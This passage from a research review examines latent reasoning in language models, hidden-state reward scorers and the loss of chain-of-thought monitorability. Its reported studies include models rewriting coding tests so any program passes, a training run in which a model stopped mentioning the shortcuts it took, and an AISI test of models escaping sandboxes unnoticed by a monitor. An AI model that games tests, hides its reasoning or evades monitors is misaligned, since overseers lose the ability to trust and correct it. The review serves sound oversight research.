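CoRe, the remedy that Su and colleagues propose, retrains the scorer's output layers for about ten steps before each generator update, using the generator's current videos and both better and worse real ones. It also keeps the generator's features close to those of good real videos. A version that only retrained the scorer raised the average of six quality measures from 81.4 to 83.6 by step 300, but the average then fell to 73.4 by step 750. The full method reached 84.1. All of that gain came from more motion, and image quality ended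 lower than it began.

This remedy would be awkward for reasoning because retraining a scorer on a model's latest attempts requires new labels, which could be used directly as the reward, as Latent-GRPO does. Retraining would be worthwhile mainly if it needed labels for only a small fraction of the attempts.

### Probes as a reward against hallucination

Prasad and colleagues also used their probes to train a language model, Gemma-3-12B. They asked it roughly 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them with web search, and the researchers trained probes to predict its verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma could keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Two further probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and the researchers trained Gemma on those scores for 360 steps. The reward also included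 Gemma's own judgement of whether each response was readable and on topic.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but only 10 percentage points come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 points come from inserting withdrawals and corrections into the answer as Gemma writes it, which leads to fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The remaining 13 points come from the withdrawals and corrections themselves. These figures also rely on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

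There was little sign of reward hacking. The model could have reduced its false claims by making fewer claims overall, but it made 63.4 per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before. Gemini rated its answers above the original model's 50.9% of the time, and most benchmark scores barely changed. Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

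However, the probes in this experiment scored the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text from the model in training. The model in training could therefore affect its reward only by changing what it wrote, as with a text reward model. The design is sensible, but it doesn't test the riskier arrangement, in which the probes score the hidden states of the model being trained.

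After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's own hidden states and found that the probes chose corrections equally well. This is encouraging, though training had not directly optimised those states. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so any mistakes it made consistently would count as successes, but manual checks by the researchers reduce this concern. They acknowledge that longer training might still lead the model to exploit the probes.

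### A "shortcut" penalty in coding

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) come closer to the riskier arrangement by using hidden states to penalise cheating. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems with GRPO. An attempt earned a reward of 0.5 if the program compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also edit the tests, although nothing in the prompt suggested it.

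Training went through three phases. For about the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts but failed, because their programs couldn't pass the new tests either. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass, and cheating became the dominant behaviour. Wu and Tang attribute the return to cheating to a shortage of rewards earned without it. When they limited how many correct attempts could count towards each update, cheating returned sooner. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B did.

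To detect cheating, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences, none about coding, that differed in whether the speaker was taking an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference between the two sentences' hidden states across 60 pairs to get a "shortcut" direction. Projecting an attempt's hidden state onto this direction separated cheating from honest attempts with an AUC of 0.97. Similar directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The method therefore needs only sentences that describe the general idea of cheating, not labelled examples of it.

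The penalty uses $z$, the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's shortcut score exceeds the average for its group. If $z$ is positive, the reward $r$ becomes

$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha = 2$. GRPO then computes advantages from the new rewards. Wu and Tang describe this as a discount, but at $\alpha = 2$ it is much harsher. The logistic function is above one half whenever $z$ is positive, so the reward turns negative for every attempt with an above-average shortcut score. At $z = 1$, a successful cheat's reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6. This may be why raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's cheating from 84.0% to 24.9%, since at $\alpha = 1$ cheating still pays something.

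The table compares this penalty with two alternatives. One removes the shortcut direction from the hidden states while the model writes its attempts. The other penalises an attempt if Claude 4.5 Haiku reads its text and judges that it exploits the tests. Wu and Tang measured how often the model cheated when it could edit the tests, and how often it solved the problems when the tests were locked. All figures are percentages.

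| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Direction removed | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from text judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Shortcut penalty | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Tests locked during training | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The shortcut penalty worked best of the three, and the extra problems solved can't come from cheating. It also cut cheating from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. But models trained with the tests locked cheated far less, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than intervening on hidden states. The text judge also achieved most of the improvement, so reading hidden states was only 7 to 9 points better. The judge's prompt was deliberately general,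 and a more specific one might have closed the gap.

The paper is unclear about where the shortcut score comes from. It describes taking the score from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, but that state would be the same for every attempt at a problem, so it couldn't separate honest attempts from cheating ones. The score presumably comes from the attempts themselves.

Models trained against a score computed from their activations can learn to improve the score without improving their behaviour. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during ordinary training, whether the tests were locked or open, but they didn't check this in models trained with the penalty. A useful follow-up would be to measure whether the direction still separates cheating from honest attempts in those models. Phi-4-mini still cheated in a quarter of its attempts, so there would be plenty of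 examples to test.

### Detecting reward hacking without training on the detector

Keeping the detector out of training avoids this problem, and Meek and colleagues use their direction only after training. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, also try to detect reward hacking as a model writes. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on datasets in which 0% to 100% of the examples showed reward hacking. They trained their detector only on the two extremes and tested it on the mixtures in between.

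For the mixed models, the detector agreed with GPT-4o's judgement of the answers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught, and a perfect score is 1. The detector's estimates also rose with the share of reward-hacking data. However, it learned to recognise which fine-tuned model had produced a hidden state, not whether a particular answer was a hack, so some of its success could come from detecting the fine-tuning itself.

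The signal was strongest early in Llama's written reasoning and towards the end of Qwen's. Meek and colleagues noticed that the reading along their direction was especially volatile shortly before Qwen3.5-27B cheated. A detector that averages over a whole attempt, as the LRM does, could miss a brief spike.

These detectors show that hidden states can carry information about reward hacking when the model isn't being trained to change those states, but they can't show how much of that information would remain if a detector became part of the reward.

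### Harder or easier to game than text?

The best argument that hidden-state scores are harder to game is that good writing alone isn't enough to get a high score. Song and colleagues blame many text reward model errors on style, length and stock phrases, which annotators tended to favour regardless of correctness. A scorer that uses the reasoning model's hidden states might detect uncertainty that confident wording hides. Prasad and colleagues argue that a simple probe on existing features has less freedom than a large reward model to learn a wrong rule from limited data. That argument applies better to SWIFT, which has 270,000 weights, than to the LRM, which has hundreds of millions.

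The experiments offer modest support. Gemma's probes selected better corrections than its written grades did, and the shortcut penalty beat a text judge. But the two kinds of scorer are less different than they sound, since a text reward model also computes its score from its own hidden states. Song and colleagues used those states to find and correct features linked to overrated steps. The important difference is that a text reward model's states come from a separate network, which stays fixed unless someone retrains it.

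Su and colleagues give three reasons why latent scores could be easier to exploit. The vectors are continuous, so an optimiser can make very small changes that text doesn't allow. The scorer reads the vectors directly, without a decoder. The gradient has only a short path from the score back to the generator, partly through features that both share. Their videos show how quickly reward hacking can set in, but the team optimised by following the scorer's gradient. GRPO uses only the value of the reward, so it may exploit a hidden-state scorer's mistakes more slowly. Results with confidence rewards suggest that it would still exploit them, because accuracy eventually collapsed in that training too.

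The risk looks greater for a model that reasons in vectors than for one that writes out its steps, because there is no text in which a person might notice the reasoning getting worse. But the evidence is indirect. None of these experiments trained a model such as Coconut or Huginn on the scores of a hidden-state scorer, and none compared text and hidden-state scorers of similar size, trained on the same labels, with thousands of attempts per question. Another useful test would be to adjust latent thoughts by following a correctness scorer's gradient and record accuracy at each step. Maths suits all of these tests because a verifier can easily show whether accuracy is still rising with the score.

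## Whether latent thoughts produce the answer, and whether people can read them

A hidden-state scorer can predict whether an answer is right even if the model doesn't use the information the scorer reads. In that case, changing that information to raise the score wouldn't improve the answer. Du and colleagues raise a related worry that Huginn may be memorising answers rather than learning to think in its latent space. Their results can't settle the question, because neither the LRM nor LTO changes a thought to test its effect on the answer.

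### Reading a thought and changing it

Decoding means working out what information a latent thought holds, either with a trained probe or by turning the vector into words. Intervention means changing the thought and checking whether the answer changes.

Suppose a model working on (3 × 2) + 1 stores the 6 in two places, $a$ and $b$, and computes its answer as $a + 1$. A probe can read the 6 perfectly from either, so probing can't show which one the model uses. Changing the stored values can, because setting $a$ to 4 changes the answer to 5, while setting $b$ to 4 leaves it at 7.

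Interventions can mislead as well. If the answer stays the same after a latent thought is changed, the model may have a second copy of the information, or may have redone the sum from the question, which is still in its input. If the answer gets worse, the change may just have produced a vector the model can't handle.

A sharper test is to replace the thought from one question with the thought from another, which researchers call activation patching. For example, they could take the thought the model produced for (2 × 2) + 1 and put it in place of the one for (3 × 2) + 1. If the thought carries the product and the model relies on it, the answer should change from 7 to 5. Accidental damage could produce any wrong answer, so getting the predicted answer over many such swaps would be strong evidence that the model uses the product carried in the thought.

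### Decoding Huginn

The simplest way to decode a hidden state is to apply the model's output head to it before the model has finished computing. This method is called the logit lens. Huginn also allows a second method, the coda lens, which first passes the state through the two coda layers:

$$\text{logit lens} = W\,\mathrm{norm}(s), \qquad \text{coda lens} = W\,\mathrm{norm}\big(C(\mathrm{norm}(s))\big)$$

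Here $s$ is the hidden state, $W$ is the output head's weight matrix, $C$ is the coda, and norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Both methods score every token in the vocabulary.

Decoded tokens can look like reasoning without showing that the model used an earlier result to compute a later one. For (3 × 2) + 1, Huginn's top token is 6 at step 32 and 7 at step 64, which is consistent with multiplying first and then adding. But the 7 could have come from a separate calculation that never used the 6. For (8 − 2) + 2, the top token stays at 6, which is wrong but is what the subtraction alone would give. These two examples also don't show how common the pattern is.

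Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for it in a larger set. They gave Huginn 2,000 arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and prompted it to answer straight away. Huginn got 19% right with 16 passes through its loop. They then kept 67 correctly answered problems whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, and tracked how highly each result ranked among the decoded tokens on every pass.

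The intermediate and final results both rose quickly in Huginn's early passes, with the final result generally ahead. If the model worked through the sums in order, the intermediate result should have risen first and the final result later. For most sums, the two swapped places at around the sixth pass. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer at that point, but they didn't investigate further. They found little evidence of step-by-step latent reasoning, but accept that their tools might have missed it.

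The test has some gaps that could bias its findings in different directions. The baseline was the word "the", which is an unlikely answer to any sum, so both results could outrank it merely because they are digits. An unrelated digit would have been a better baseline. Keeping only correct answers also removes cases like (8 − 2) + 2, where a calculation that stalled halfway would be easiest to see. The model could also have completed both steps within a single pass, which the pass-by-pass ranks would not show.

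The decoded tokens depend heavily on the choice of lens. For the last of the four looped layers, the logit lens gave tokens such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 from the same hidden state. For the first looped layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words like "answer". Someone using only one lens could easily mistake an informative state for a meaningless one.

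*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compared Huginn with another looped model, Ouro, and an ordinary model, Qwen. It measured, on eight prompts, how often the logit lens's top token matched the next token the model produced.

| Hidden states | Matches the token produced |
|---|---|
| Huginn, throughout the loop | 15–25% |
| Huginn, after the coda | 63% |
| Qwen, layers 8 to 40 | 9% at most |
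| Ouro, partway through a loop | 1–7% |
| Ouro, at the points where training scored its predictions | 64–71% |

Huginn probably stays at a steady 15–25% because its number of passes varied during training, so the same output head had to work with states from many different depths. This kept all of the states somewhat decodable, which suggests that developers can make latent states easier to read by changing how they train a model.

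Huginn's flat profile is hard to reconcile with the sharp swings between layers that Lu and colleagues found, although the two studies used different prompts and measured different things. Matching the next token is also a limited kind of readability, because an overseer would want to read the steps that never appear in the output, and the next token is about to appear there anyway.

Without written reasoning, Huginn solves few GSM8K problems, and extra passes through its loop help little. When Lu and colleagues stopped the model from writing out its steps, it solved 3.11% of the problems with 4 passes, 4.93% with 32 and 4.62% with 256. Going from 4 to 32 passes solved about 24 more of the 1,319 problems. With written steps, the model solved 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under lenient marking.

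Most of Huginn's correct answers in Du and colleagues' GSM8K experiments must therefore have depended on written steps, so the LRM was largely scoring the latent states that produced those steps rather than latent reasoning that replaced them.

### Disturbing Coconut's thoughts

Coconut is a better subject for interventions because its latent thoughts replace written reasoning steps. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) therefore compares the two forms of reasoning by perturbing the written tokens when the model reasons in text and the latent thoughts when it uses Coconut. In one example, the model receives a request from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. A probe estimates the probability that the request is malicious, and the researchers shift the hidden states layer by layer to lower that estimate.

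Using a probe to choose the direction of a change is more informative than adding random noise, because most random directions have little to do with the property being tested. But comparing the two kinds of reasoning is only fair if the probe works equally well on both and the shifts are of similar size. Otherwise, latent thoughts could look unimportant only because researchers shifted them in a less relevant direction.

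Sampling experiments by You et al. show that Coconut's answers depend on its thoughts to some extent, because adding noise only to the thoughts raised coverage. However, noise can change an answer even if the thought vector holds nothing like a reasoning step, just as rewording a question can.

Coconut's thoughts are usually seen as a scratchpad that the model uses while it answers. Coconut's developers go further and compare them to a breadth-first search, which explores several next steps in parallel. *The Weight of Silence* tests the scratchpad view with interventions on a chess model. Its subtitle, "A Causal Case for Weights Over the Scratchpad", suggests that the benefit of latent training may lie mainly in the model's weights rather than in the vectors it produces for a particular position.

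If a model hardly uses its latent thoughts, adjusting them one question at a time would do little to improve its answers. This would be less of a problem for methods like Dropout-GRPO, which train the weights through the latent thoughts. Chess is a narrow test, though, and a model might rely more on its latent thoughts for problems where it has to keep track of several intermediate numbers.

### One dominant token, or one repeated vector

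In practice, soft thinking mostly follows the most probable token in each blend, so it explores fewer alternatives than it was designed to. Given a 60/40 blend of "add" and "subtract", for example, the model tends to continue much as if it had chosen "add".

This is disappointing for performance but makes oversight easier, because printing the top token at each step should give a fairly good transcript of the reasoning. The transcript would become less reliable if training taught the model to rely more on the rest of the blend, as Latent-GRPO tries to do.

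*Latent Thoughts Tuning*, a paper from ICML 2026, reports that when earlier systems used raw hidden states as latent thoughts, the thoughts tended to collapse until they were almost indistinguishable, especially in larger models, and that this made the models worse. If every step produces nearly the same vector, the sequence can't record much progress from one step to the next, and there is little difference between individual thoughts on which to base a reward.

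However, vectors that are nearly the same by cosine similarity can still differ in ways a model can use. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. A probe that reads only the second number would separate them perfectly, and a later layer of the model could too. Similarity scores alone therefore can't prove that collapsed thoughts are empty. The fall in accuracy is more convincing evidence that something useful has been lost.

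*Latent Thoughts Tuning* builds each latent thought by combining a summary of what the model has processed so far with a prediction of what it would probably write next. The model also learns to switch between latent and written reasoning based on how confident it is. The paper reports more accurate answers and shorter responses on standard maths tests. Like soft thinking, this method ties latent thoughts more closely to words, which may make them easier to decode. However, better accuracy doesn't show that people can read them.

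### What people lose without written reasoning

So far, the evidence that people can read latent thoughts is weak. This matters for safety because developers use written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models which think in human language offer a unique opportunity, because a monitor can read their reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave. They also call this opportunity fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

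Their argument depends on the fact that a Transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next token. On a hard problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so some of the computation passes through text. Korbak and colleagues trust the written reasoning of models trained to reason this way more than that of ordinary models prompted to think aloud, because the ordinary models' text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output.

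A model that reasons in latent vectors does not need to write out its reasoning. Rewarding it for correct answers, as Latent-GRPO does, strengthens whatever vectors lead to those answers, whether or not anyone can interpret them. People can still check the final answer to a maths problem, but when an agent works for hours on someone's computer, its reasoning may be the only early sign that something is wrong.

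One of the two main replies is that written reasoning is often unfaithful. An answer can depend on considerations that the model never writes down, and a model can compose a plausible explanation after reaching its answer. On this view, switching to latent reasoning would mean losing a safeguard that was never reliable. The other reply is that researchers can probe hidden states directly, and might find information that is missing from the text.

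The first reply is strongest for easy tasks, where a model can reach its answer without writing anything and the text may play no part in producing it. It is weaker for tasks that the model can't do without writing, because the answer then depends partly on the text. Even imperfect written reasoning helps monitors a lot. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far better when they saw a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

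The probes that detected cheating on coding tests give the second reply some support. But a probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, so a probe for cheating would probably miss a plan to copy files. A person reading text can notice a plan that nobody had thought to look for. Probes may also stop working if their scores become part of the training reward.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought until interpretability methods offer similar insight. This is a reasonable compromise, and nothing in the work on Huginn or Coconut comes close to meeting that condition. The qualification "all else equal" allows many exceptions, though, because developers usually adopt latent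 reasoning to improve performance or reduce cost.

### Google's accidental penalty

Written reasoning can also become less informative without any change to the model's architecture. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

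The figures can be combined if the 26% rise fairly reflects the increase in the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention about 11. By the end there would be 126, with about 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would therefore have increased about fourfold, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only about 10%. The much larger fall in shortcut-related words suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention.

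In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them, although the run was small and wasn't part of training any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

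The case shows that a monitor can become less useful when training acts on what the monitor reads. Google could discover this by comparing what the model wrote with what its solutions did. The same check on a latent reasoner would require an independent way to tell what its thoughts contained. Because the case concerns text, it also can't show how hidden states would respond to a similar penalty.

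### Monitoring frontier models in late 2026

Latent reasoning became a more immediate concern in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth, the same general technique as Huginn's loop. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the reaction. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't reliably understand. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

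Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring written reasoning and that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth is how much computation the model can do in sequence before it has to write something down. If the figure is right, Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning on long tasks, so it is a long way from a model that thinks entirely in vectors. Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence.

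Pachocki has also warned against a race towards models that people can't monitor, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Pachocki co-authored Korbak's 2025 paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report this to the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI.

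Limited depth doesn't guarantee that a model will need to write out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the results, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for previously tested models. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model spent thinking.

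The difficulty of problems that a model could solve without writing out its steps rose almost sevenfold, even though Astra's depth is at most twice that of a model from 2023. Some of the improvement may come from recurrence, but the test doesn't isolate its effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that certain changes to the architecture improve reasoning without written steps, and so does making the underlying model better at predicting text. Avoiding latent reasoning would therefore slow the loss of readable reasoning but probably not stop it.

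OpenAI also studied how well models can control what they write in their reasoning, and found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Neither ability perfectly measures how hard a model is to monitor, but OpenAI says that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

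*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's full report, reaches a similar conclusion from tests of models before release. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

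One AISI test gives some idea of what monitoring might be like if nobody could read a model's reasoning. Models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

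The 45% excludes the 64% of test runs in which Mythos refused to try. If it carried out an attempt in all the others, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so the result measures ability rather than how often the model would try to escape in normal use. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

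AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. If it does, overseers will lose one of their best sources of information. For now, AISI considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out, but sees no sign that the decline in its usefulness will reverse by itself.
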